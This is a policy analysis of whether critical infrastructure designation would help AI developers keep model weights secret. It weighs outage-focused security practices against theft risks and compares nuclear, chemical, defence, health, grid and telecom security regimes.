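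Mitch and colleagues rate the security that voluntary cooperation as a whole would achieve as "low", below that of three schemes with binding requirements. Companies could take the help they liked and ignore the rest. Designation as critical infrastructure without new legal duties would have much the same limitation.

### What CISA can deliver at present

A tool can help only if someone is available to provide it. When the Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025, infrastructure operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to federal threat intelligence and cybersecurity support, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The gap lasted more than a year. Of the services affected, threat intelligence is the most relevant to theft.

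The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, restores legal protection for confidential talks. The government has exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise require public notice of meetings. AFCEA reports that its meetings are closed, although CISA must publish the agendas. CyberScoop notes that records of the talks remain subject to freedom of information requests. A developer would therefore want to know whether an exemption from those requests, such as the one for trade secrets, protected what it said about its defences.

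ANCHOR-CI could suit AI developers better than CIPAC did. It allows councils that cut across sectors or represent a particular industry, so developers might get a forum without waiting for a sector of their own. But it will initially run for only two years, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, and the secretary of homeland security decides whether to extend it.

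CISA is also short of people. Mitch and colleagues report that government efficiency reviews in early 2025 reduced its red team staff. Red teaming is probably the CISA service that would do most to test how well a developer protects its weights. Military red teams also have staffing problems, and there is plenty of demand for them within the Pentagon. In September 2026 CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). Even if it fills the posts quickly, the recruits will have to serve 16 sectors, and few are likely to know much about AI weights.

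CISA also has other priorities. Its strategic plan, published in October, gives special attention to supplier security and mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The agency still has an acting director, and in late November *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a "leadership vacuum" across the government's cybersecurity posts.

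The White House has given its AI task force much of the job that CISA would be expected to do. President Trump announced in October that the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations and AI companies, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). CISA had no visible role in the task force then or a month later. This evidence comes from officials' public statements, so CISA staff may be advising the task force privately, but developers that want help against spies now have little reason to go to CISA first.

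## Where keeping a model online conflicts with keeping it secret

According to the second half of premise 4 of the mismatch argument, measures that keep a service running sometimes make copying easier. Many of these measures come from industries such as electricity and water, where operators usually have more to fear from an outage than from the theft of a document.

### What industrial operators put first

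Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water plant. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, written for the federal standards institute NIST, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) write that security for these systems typically puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety above all three. In ordinary office computing, by contrast, they consider confidentiality and integrity paramount and momentary downtime a minor risk.

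This order of priorities affects everyday decisions. An office can restart a faulty server at once, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, so security updates often wait. Operators may stay logged in around the clock. If a plant can't lock an account after repeated failed logins, under the guide it can alert security staff instead.

The guide also describes a permission scheme, meant to protect integrity and availability, that ranks the right to read data below the right to change it. This makes sense for a pump, because reading the pressure can't burst a pipe. The ranking is less suited to keeping model weights secret, because anyone who can read the weights file can copy all of it.

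NIST's guide is voluntary for private companies. It would apply directly to a data centre's cooling and power controls, but only by analogy to the servers that hold weights. Still, it shows which habits an experienced infrastructure engineer might bring to an AI developer.

### Why developers can't lock weights away

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) argues that nearly all the social benefit of model weights comes from using them online, and that this makes them harder to protect than other valuable software. The company contrasts them with the master keys that underpin secure websites. The owner of such a key can keep it permanently off the internet and split it into pieces, so that several people must use it together. Cryptocurrency owners can likewise keep their keys in an offline "cold wallet".

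Weights have to be on a working server because the model uses them to answer each question. Researchers also need them on the computers they use for training. Some chips can use a secret key without ever releasing it, but they perform only a few kinds of operation. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models, though these devices would have to do far more arithmetic.

OpenAI's point applies most strongly to a model that is being sold. A developer can store a retired model offline and keep an unreleased one on a private network that customers can't reach.

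Confidential computing could make it safer to keep weights on a working server. Normally a company can encrypt weights on a disk or while sending them, but must decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. With confidential computing, the chip first proves its identity and authenticity. The developer then releases a decryption key that only that chip, or an approved group of chips, can use. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip, so a copy taken from the disk would be useless.

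In 2024, OpenAI called the technology for AI chips nascent and warned that versions for ordinary processors had contained vulnerabilities. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production as of mid-2024. OpenAI has shown small signs of progress since then. Its 2025 security policy for data centres in partner countries lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections, and an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, describes a core security team for trusted computing and cryptography.

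*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes important gaps that remained in the technology in March 2026. It is a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, written by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depended on a protected area in the server's main processor. Chip makers didn't promise to stop someone with physical access to the hardware, and existing products couldn't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

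Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip's security no longer depends on the main processor. The other is to run only blocks of code that the developer has already checked, alone and in combination. The second approach doesn't require the chip maker's help but may be more complicated for the developer. New security features in chips take years to develop, so for now most conflicts between secrecy and continuity remain.

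### More copies and more sites

Suppose a developer runs a model from one data centre. Each year the site has a 1 percent chance of an outage and a 2 percent chance of a breach that leaks the weights. The developer then opens two more sites with the same risks, each holding a full copy of the weights and able to run the whole service alone.

The service now fails completely only if all three sites fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the weights stay secret only if all three sites avoid a breach, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 percent. The yearly chance of theft has risen from 2 percent to 5.9 percent.

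| Sites | Yearly chance of total outage | Yearly chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.6% |

The second site provides nearly all the benefit, cutting the chance of a total outage by 0.99 percentage points. The third site cuts it by less than 0.01 points, but adds almost as much risk of theft as the second did. A developer that cares about both outages and theft has good reason to stop at two sites, unless it needs the others to serve more customers.

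The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, which is often untrue. The Iranian drone strikes disabled two of Amazon's supposedly separate zones, and a bad software update could stop every site at once. If a tenth of each site's outage risk came from a shared cause, the chance of losing all three would be about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the figure in the table. But the calculation also overstates the risk in one way, because it counts any year in which all three sites fail as a total outage, even if they fail in different months.

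The theft figure could also be too high or too low. If all three sites use the same login system and a breach of that system is the only real danger, the risk stays at 2 percent despite the extra sites. If the third site is in a rented building with weaker security and a 5 percent chance of a breach, the total rises to 8.8 percent. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo the protection of the others.

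A developer could offset the added risk by improving security at every site. To keep the total chance of theft at 2 percent with three sites, it would have to cut the risk at each to about 0.67 percent. This is harder when the sites belong to different cloud companies or are in different countries. OpenAI's policy for partner countries states that some advanced models may pose risks incompatible with certain locations, and it requires a risk evaluation before each new model goes to a site.

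Demand is probably a bigger reason than continuity to keep extra copies of the weights, since a popular model may need more chips than one building can hold. A developer that already runs ten sites to meet demand may need no further copies for continuity.

### Failover and emergency access

Failover means switching a service to a second site when the first stops. It works fastest if the second site already has the weights and the key to decrypt them, but then a thief could steal both from that site. The developer could instead store an encrypted copy at the second site and have two employees approve the release of the key. This is safer, but the service stays down until both approve.

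Failover also lets an attacker choose the target. Someone who can't get into the main site might knock it offline, forcing the developer to switch to a standby site that fewer people watch. To avoid this kind of weakness, Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to protect a backup communication link as well as the main one, and the same advice makes sense for a backup data centre.

Attackers could also target the link between sites. Under the draft SL5 standard, traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. But Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether even several such devices in a row could protect a long-distance connection from a hostile state.

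Emergency access is another source of conflict. Engineers often keep "break glass" accounts, which let someone bypass the usual controls in a crisis. If the login system fails, such an account may be the only way to restore the service. RAND's experts worried about these accounts because they can give one person every relevant encryption key. Some belong to legal or compliance staff, who may be easier to deceive than security engineers.

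RAND's measures for its highest security level would rule out any alternative way to recover a key. They would also forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. Both rules stop a thief from gaining access by faking an emergency, but the first also means that losing a key could make the copy of the weights it protects permanently unreadable.

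*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research systems, describes a less drastic approach in which several people must approve access to storage containing sensitive weights, and the access expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI also allows exceptions, with extra controls to compensate, because research needs change quickly.

Developers can avoid part of the conflict by separating permission to repair a service from permission to read its weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file. An emergency account could therefore let an engineer restart a server or move customers to another one without being able to open the weights. The account wouldn't help if the weights file were damaged, but most outages probably don't involve that.

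### Whether to shut down when a breach is suspected

If a security team sees signs of an intruder near the weights, the safest way to protect their secrecy is often to disconnect the system immediately, before the intruder can finish copying them. An industrial operator would hesitate more. Stouffer and colleagues warn that disconnecting equipment or shutting down a process during a cyberattack can itself disrupt operations, and they advise operators to work out the effects in advance. They also suggest placing some automatic blocking tools away from the control equipment, so that a mistaken response is less likely to interfere with that equipment.

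OpenAI's May 2024 statement leans towards secrecy. It proposes research into remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after unauthorised access or a suspected compromise. Many suspected compromises are false alarms. If one alarm in twenty is real, a developer that always shuts down will interrupt its customers needlessly nineteen times for each intruder it stops. That could still be worthwhile if the shutdowns last a few minutes and the model is dangerous, but not if a hospital has no other way to do the model's work.

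A saboteur who learns how to set off a kill switch's alarm can take the service down without gaining access to the weights. If the switch wipes data, the developer will want another copy elsewhere in case of a mistake, and that copy needs protecting too.

Developers have options short of a full shutdown. They could cut the connections that carry large amounts of data out of the building but keep answering short questions. Or they could take only the newest model offline and switch its customers to an older one. NIST's guide recommends a similar approach for industrial equipment, which it calls graceful degradation. A plant moves from full automation to partial automation and then to manual operation, instead of stopping all at once.

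Whether a developer should shut down a model when it suspects someone is stealing the weights depends partly on who uses the model. Shutting down an unreleased model delays the developer's own research, while shutting down a widely used one affects people who had no part in the decision. A developer that had promised regulators or customers a very reliable service would have a reason to wait for better evidence of theft, but a thief could use that time to finish copying the weights.

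### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that such limits are attractive because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits.

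A one-terabyte weights file contains eight trillion bits. Sending it out of the building would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

If the developer applies the same limit to transfers between its own sites, recovery slows down just as much. Suppose a fire destroys a site's storage and the developer must send a fresh copy of the weights from another city. The transfer would take 22 hours at the higher limit and three months at the lower one. Each new version of the model would take just as long to reach every site.

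The draft SL5 standard requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted physical drives. A drive can cross the country in a day, which is far quicker than sending a terabyte at 1 megabit per second, but someone must guard it on the way. Training across several sites would be disrupted more, because the computers normally exchange data all the time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that such training might have to synchronise once a day by drive, or might not be feasible at all.

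The 93-day figure assumes the thief takes an uncompressed one-terabyte file and the limit covers every way out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) challenges the first assumption, because a thief who compresses the weights has less to send. If compression halved the file, the theft would take about 46 days. Stealing a larger model would take longer. The second assumption fails if the developer forgets about a maintenance connection, or if an employee can walk out with a drive.

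The limit on outgoing data must also leave enough bandwidth for customers. A conversation that produces 50 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs 1,600 bits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow about 600 conversations at once. A service with a million simultaneous conversations would need around 1.6 gigabits per second across all its sites. A thief who secretly used 1 percent of that capacity could remove a terabyte in about six days.

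RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting a model's output. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate users. Differences in how models are used may help explain the disagreement, since a strict limit is much easier to live with for an internal model with a few hundred users than for a chatbot used around the world, particularly one that also produces images.

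*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes narrowing this gap by compressing the answers. Ordinary language generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer could lower the limit on outgoing data without cutting off its customers. In the paper's most restrictive design, the strongest model sends out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. The developer could then set a very strict limit for the strongest model, but the service would be more complicated and have more parts that can fail.

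A limit on volume does little against distillation. It also does not reliably stop a related method, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which an attacker uses a model's public interface to recover approximate weights over time. To prevent either, a developer has to look for suspicious usage patterns and restrict particular accounts, which may sometimes block an honest customer.

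### Isolated networks

The strictest way to control outgoing data is to have no outside connection. In the draft SL5 standard, the network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models is "air-gapped", with no connection to any external network. The weights are kept in smaller enclaves inside that network, each confined to one building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run.

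OpenAI has objected that "airgap" is a vague term for AI services, which must connect to their users. It prefers what it calls flexible isolation, in which sensitive work can run without internet access while staff have a carefully designed way to manage the machines. The company acknowledges that this doesn't suit internet-facing tools.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the two documents are mostly about different models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best models would be worth more inside the company than on sale. Such a developer could isolate a model without turning away customers, whereas completely isolating a public chatbot would end the service.

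Even an internal network is harder to run when it is isolated. Staff can't download an urgent software fix directly, and an outside specialist can't log in to diagnose a fault. Under the draft standard, data from outside must go through automatic checks and human review in a separate area, in case it contains something designed to corrupt a model. These restrictions improve security but may lengthen an outage. Isolation also doesn't guarantee secrecy. RAND cites malware that states have built to get into air-gapped networks.

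Industrial operators sometimes use a milder form of isolation, a gateway that lets data travel in only one direction. A power station might use one to send readings to head office while blocking any commands sent back. This protects the equipment, but the same setup would not suit a system that stores model weights, where the main worry is data getting out. Reversing the gateway would keep the weights in, but it would also stop the model's answers from leaving. One-way gateways may therefore be more useful for delivering new software to an isolated training network than for running a public service.

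### Controls that serve both aims

The conflicts above mostly concern redundancy and recovery. Premise 4 is much less convincing for measures that prevent a break-in, because an intruder who can copy a model can often destroy it too.

In RAND's list of past attacks, similar methods led to different kinds of damage. In 2015, attackers used deceptive emails to gain control of part of Ukraine's power grid. Attackers are also thought to have begun the huge theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management by tricking people into giving up their login details. Hackers stole a senior engineer's password at the Sands casino company and wiped its network, while others used an employee's password to steal sensitive data from the password manager LastPass. Better password protection could have helped in each case, whatever the attackers' goal.

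Access control, which limits who can do what on a system, helps protect against both theft and sabotage. Segmentation does too, by dividing a network into zones so that a break-in at one point doesn't open up the rest. NIST's guide advises operators to allow connections only between neighbouring zones, and to consider making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. These rules are meant to protect machinery, but a developer could also use them to protect weights. OpenAI's research network already blocks outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list.

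Intruder detection also helps keep a model both online and secret, and it may work better on industrial networks and AI servers than in an ordinary office. Stouffer and colleagues note that industrial equipment sends fairly predictable traffic, which makes unusual activity easier to spot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes servers that run AI models as similarly predictable, since they do little except receive questions and return answers in a consistent format. A server that began sending large files to an unfamiliar address would stand out.

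Four of the seven major security objectives in NIST's guide would help directly against copying: restricting access to the network, restricting access to the building, protecting individual components and detecting incidents. A fifth, preventing unauthorised changes to data, mainly protects integrity. Only the last two, keeping the system working in bad conditions and restoring it afterwards, are specifically about continuity, and they produce most of the conflicts.

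Even for prevention, a developer would have to depart from the industrial ranking of permissions by treating read access to the full weights as one of the most sensitive permissions it can grant.

Most of these conflicts would also exist without critical infrastructure status. Customers already want a reliable service, so a developer has to decide about extra sites and emergency accounts whether or not the government is involved. The status would make theft easier only if officials persuaded the developer to add copies of the weights, or ways to access them, that it would not otherwise have had. Officials could avoid this by concentrating on backup power, spare cooling equipment and additional fibre links, which make an outage less likely without requiring another copy.

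## Infrastructure sectors whose rules already guard against theft and disclosure

Premise 3 of the mismatch argument holds that the tools attached to critical infrastructure status are meant to keep services running. The main objection is that several designated sectors already have rules against theft or disclosure. Nuclear fuel manufacturers must guard their fuel against theft, hospitals must keep patients' records private, and defence contractors must protect weapon designs from foreign spies. If the government can demand this of them, it could presumably demand the same of AI developers.

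The objection would be strongest if a rule treated copying as a harm in itself and the duty came from the sector's status as critical infrastructure. The rules differ widely in how they treat copying, but each comes from a separate law, order or contract rather than from that status.

| Industry | What the rules protect | Does copying alone count as harm? | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Material suitable for weapons | No, a thief must remove the material | Atomic Energy Act |
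| Nuclear security | Security plans and similar details | Yes, because a copy could help an attacker | Atomic Energy Act |
| Chemicals | Dangerous chemicals | No, a thief must remove the chemicals | A statute that expired in 2023 |
| Defence, unclassified | Sensitive military information | Yes | Contract clause |
| Defence, classified | Secret and Top Secret information | Yes | Executive order and contracts |
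| Health care | Patients' information | Yes | Health privacy statute (HIPAA) |
| Electricity | Details of grid control systems | Yes, because a copy could help an attacker | Energy Policy Act of 2005 |

Three of these legal foundations are older than the sector system, which dates from 1998. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and HIPAA in 1996, and a 1993 executive order established the programme for contractors that handle classified information.

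### Nuclear material and security plans

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, sets "design basis threats", which describe the kinds of attack certain operators must be able to defeat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* provision contains one for sabotage that releases radiation and another for theft or diversion of material suitable for weapons. Both involve well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. Both also include a cyber attack.

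According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the sabotage threat generally applies to power reactors and to the fuel plants with the most sensitive material, while the theft threat generally applies only to those fuel plants. The Commission therefore considers what a thief could do with a site's contents, even if few people would notice the site closing. Officials could apply the same reasoning to an AI model with dangerous abilities but few users, which the loss-of-function test leaves out.

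Stealing nuclear material differs from copying a file. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, the plant has a kilogram less, and staff can discover the loss by weighing and counting their stock.

The rules on security plans come closer to the problem of copying. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards information* section requires the Commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of details such as a site's security procedures and the location of vital equipment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* provision, anyone who produces or receives this information must protect it, even if they hold no nuclear licence. The regulations also normally require a work-related reason, an FBI criminal records check and a background check before a person can see it. Someone who secretly photographs a security plan causes the harm the rule is meant to prevent, even without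 taking the original.

Congress protected nuclear security plans because disclosure could make theft or diversion of nuclear material, or sabotage of a plant, significantly more likely. If a plan leaks, the operator can change the guards' routes and move the cameras, which makes the plan less useful to a thief. But a thief who copies model weights has the dangerous thing itself, and the developer can't change the copy.

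This part of the law is a better model for algorithmic secrets, which are also valuable mainly for what they help someone build. It limits the Commission to the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public, and AI researchers would probably want the same limit in any rule about what they may discuss.

Even the nuclear industry's security rules may become looser. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would replace many detailed instructions with broader performance goals. It would also change the rules for cybersecurity and for handling safeguards information. The Commission estimates that the full proposal would save the industry between $557 million and about $1 billion over 30 years, and maintains that security would remain adequate.

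### Chemical plants before and after 2023

The federal programme for high-risk chemical plants, known as CFATS, began in 2007. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) lists theft and diversion as one of four main security issues, alongside accidental or deliberate releases, sabotage and the plant's importance to the government or economy. A plant could therefore count as high-risk because its chemicals might be stolen. For certain chemical weapons ingredients, a company had to report to the government if it held a combined total of 100 grams or more in transport packaging.

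The programme's definition of risk was also broader than the general definition of critical infrastructure. A plant was high-risk if "terrorist attack, compromise, infiltration, or exploitation" could have serious consequences, and any of these can happen without stopping the plant.

However, neither the programme's theft standard nor its computer standard clearly covered a hacker who copied a valuable formula without sabotaging anything. The theft standard required plants to deter the theft or diversion of dangerous chemicals. The computer standard required them to deter "cyber sabotage", for instance by keeping intruders out of the systems that control chemical processes. Companies did have to guard their security records against disclosure, but as with nuclear plans, the purpose was to avoid helping an attacker.

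Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that the agency can no longer inspect plants under the programme or require them to follow their security plans.

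The chemical industry is still a critical infrastructure sector, and CISA is still its lead agency. But *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that high-risk plants are now responsible for dealing with their own security risks. The industry kept its status after the duty to prevent theft ended. This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, and it supports the claim that such duties don't come from the status.

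The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) points out that the legal separation is less complete in practice. CISA used plants' mandatory incident reports to improve its voluntary guidance for the whole sector. Checks against the terrorism watchlist supported other protections, such as limits on who could use important computers. Regulation can also encourage companies to cooperate voluntarily. Offshore oil and gas companies, which have security duties under maritime law, work more closely with the government than some less regulated parts of their industry.

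The officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed said that losing the watchlist checks was the most serious problem for plant operators. Private companies can't search the list themselves. In May 2026 CISA was exploring whether its role as lead agency gave it enough authority to set up a new vetting process. If it does, critical infrastructure status would provide a tool against malicious insiders, and premise 3 would need another exception. GAO has recommended only that CISA offer such vetting to plants that want it, which would not restore the old duties.

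CISA's ability to help has shrunk too. Its chemical-sector staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and industry representatives told GAO that they had less contact with the agency about security weaknesses. The law's expiry can't fully explain the decline, because CISA still had the 214 employees after it expired.

### Defence contractors

The defence industrial base, made up of companies that supply the armed forces, has the rules that deal most directly with copying. A Pentagon contract clause for sensitive but unclassified information, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to follow cybersecurity standards and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It defines a "compromise" to include disclosure to unauthorised people and the possible copying of information to unauthorised media.

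The words "may have" matter when a theft leaves few traces. A defence contractor that finds an intruder but can't tell whether the intruder took any data has less discretion not to report the incident than an AI developer would have under CISA's proposed reporting rule. The clause also requires contractors to preserve images of affected computers for at least 90 days so that investigators can study what happened.

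Like the pending rules for other federal contractors, the clause would not normally cover weights that a developer had trained for commercial customers.

Companies that handle classified information must join the National Industrial Security Program, which sets detailed rules for storing secrets and deciding who may see them. The programme treats unauthorised disclosure as a harm in itself, even if it doesn't disrupt anyone's work. A person who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison. These rules come closer than any other infrastructure rules to what an AI developer would need to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

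The government can set such strict rules because it controls the information. A company that refuses to comply doesn't get the contract or the information. An AI developer creates its own weights and can sell access to them without the government's permission, so officials would need some other way to make it comply. Federal contracts give the government some influence, but less over a developer that earns most of its money from private customers.

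### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the clearest case of a secrecy rule in an industry that must also keep operating. Hospitals must protect patients' information from unauthorised access even if an intruder does not interrupt treatment. HIPAA's security rule also covers the availability and integrity of electronic records, and requires a procedure for reaching them in an emergency. AI developers face a similar choice in deciding how much emergency access to give their engineers.

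A hospital can't cancel a stolen medical record, just as a developer can't cancel stolen weights. The main difference is that a hospital that leaks one patient's record has still protected the others, while a developer that leaks one complete copy of its best model has lost nearly everything it was trying to keep secret. Rules that accept occasional breaches across a large industry would therefore be too weak for frontier weights.

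HIPAA also applies to far more organisations than an AI rule would. Mitch and colleagues put the number of health care providers, insurers and related organisations at more than one million. The Department of Health and Human Services can't visit them all regularly, so it relies on random audits, complaints and breach reports. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could visit each one several times a year.

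### Electricity

The security standards for the American power grid grew out of blackouts. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. This led to voluntary reliability rules and an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Mitch and colleagues say the standards are meant to improve the grid's security and reliability.

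NERC's CIP-011 standard requires utilities to protect information about important grid control systems from unauthorised access. This information might include a network diagram that shows how to reach the computers controlling a large substation. A critic of premise 3 could cite CIP-011 as a confidentiality rule within a reliability programme.

But NERC's standard keeps the diagram secret to prevent compromises that could make the grid malfunction or become unstable. If officials copied this approach for AI, they might protect diagrams of a developer's data centres and ignore the weights, because losing a copy of the weights doesn't make the service less reliable. The electricity example therefore supports premise 3 more than it undermines it.

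### Why lawmakers and industries made security compulsory

Mitch and colleagues find three reasons for the security regimes they compare. Some regimes deal with weak links, some try to prevent catastrophes, and others protect sensitive data. All three reasons are based on the idea that companies would not otherwise do enough.

The electric grid is the standard example of weak links. Utilities share electricity during periods of high demand, so one badly protected company can cause problems for its neighbours. The payment card industry had a similar problem with fraud and wrote its own security rules. AI developers are less closely connected, since a break-in at one doesn't normally disable another. They could still be weak links, because if five developers have models of similar ability, a foreign state seeking that ability needs to steal from only the one with the worst security.

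The nuclear and chemical rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. An attack on a plant may kill people living nearby, while the owner may lose a factory, so the owner has too little reason to pay for the best protection. This reasoning fits weight theft well if the stolen model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a weapon. It is less convincing if the model's main value to the thief is commercial.

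Rules for sensitive data protect information that others have entrusted to an organization, such as the medical histories patients give hospitals or the plans the military gives contractors. An AI developer's weights are its own property, and the people a stolen model might hurt usually haven't entrusted the developer with anything. The developer may also hold customers' data, but protecting that data wouldn't necessarily protect the model.

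An AI rule would therefore probably take its justification from the nuclear and chemical industries and many of its methods from the classified programme. It would require a company to guard its own property for other people's safety, as the chemical rules did, but it would treat an unauthorised copy of the weights as a loss even if the company still had the original.

### How well the rules work

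The record of these regimes gives reason for caution. For years the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on health organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. According to Mitch and colleagues, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, while complaints and incidents rose. In 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that the department's audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

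The Pentagon also initially let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements, but 2019 audits of a sample of contractors found missing multifactor logins, poor handling of known software flaws and badly protected information. The Pentagon has since required many contractors to undergo independent assessments.

Inspections are especially important for secrecy, because a contractor with poor security may never notice the theft that would have revealed the problem. If the government asked AI developers to certify the security of their own weights, some would probably overestimate it.

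Inspections can also miss problems. The payment card industry uses automatic scans to check whether companies meet its rules, but independent tests found that some scanners didn't reliably detect known weaknesses. Some companies still received certificates despite serious flaws.

GAO (2026) reported that the government agency overseeing classified contractors, which has just over 470 staff for this work, carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 unresolved vulnerabilities. These numbers don't measure how many secrets reached foreign governments, and a high count might mean only that inspectors were thorough. GAO suggested several options for improving the programme, including changing how often the agency reviews contractors. The Pentagon agreed to act and in August set out a plan to finish by September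 2027.

Rules can also go out of date. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. AI developers change their hardware and training methods far more often than chemical plants replace their equipment, so guidance for them would go out of date sooner.

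Leaving the rules to industry has its own risks. A 2019 review found that the grid's standards, which utilities help to write, didn't fully cover the cybersecurity practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. NERC also struggled to make companies follow its rules before Congress gave it the power to penalise them.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produces the best security, because too little information about companies' performance is public. The cases give fairly good evidence that voluntary promises and self-assessment are not enough, but much less guidance on whether an AI rule modelled on nuclear security would prevent more thefts than one modelled on defence contracts.

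### Salt Typhoon

Communications is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as its lead agency, and it has faced a major espionage campaign. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several telephone and internet companies. The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. They had also gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December the White House had counted at least nine affected American companies, though customers' calls and internet connections continued to work.

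The sector's status didn't prevent the intrusions, which is consistent with RAND's doubts about how well the system protects companies from foreign states. But nobody can know what would have happened without the status, and government monitoring seems to have helped. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that the agency's analysts had seen the same hackers on federal networks before anyone recognised the wider campaign, and that this had helped investigators.

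Telephone companies already had a legal duty to protect the confidentiality of customers' records, and a 1994 law required them to control access to their wiretapping systems. The Salt Typhoon hackers got in despite both requirements, so an excessive focus on outages can't fully explain the breach. Supporters of a new secrecy law for AI would need to explain how it would be enforced better than these requirements were.

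In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission interpreted the 1994 law as requiring companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it reversed that interpretation that November. As with the chemical plants, the government changed the industry's security duties but not its place on the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

Model weights may be easier to defend than call records. A telephone company has to protect old equipment spread across the country, and many of its employees and systems need the records every day. A developer can keep its weights in a few data centres and let very few people read the whole file. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas spies who want to follow someone's calls need continuing access, which gives defenders more chances to find them.

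## Ways to add protection of secrets to government oversight of AI developers

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would not by itself require developers to keep their model weights secret, so that requirement would have to be added. Congress could attach it to the designation or have a separate regulator impose it. The government could also write it into federal contracts, or companies could accept it voluntarily.

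Mitch and colleagues sketched a regulator, a purchasing scheme and two voluntary schemes, and rated each. They did not rate designation combined with a binding standard.

| Design | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate law with its own regulator | High | High | Low |
| Conditions on federal purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
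| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are untested judgements about schemes that don't exist yet, and they are based mostly on each scheme's legal form. The separate law scores high on compliance, for example, because it would cover every developer of high-risk models and could punish those that don't comply. But the health privacy law also has strong legal authority, and auditors still found many organisations without basic safeguards. The study is also slightly inconsistent about industry certification, which gets the best mark for a light burden in the summary but is rated a "moderate" burden in a later table.

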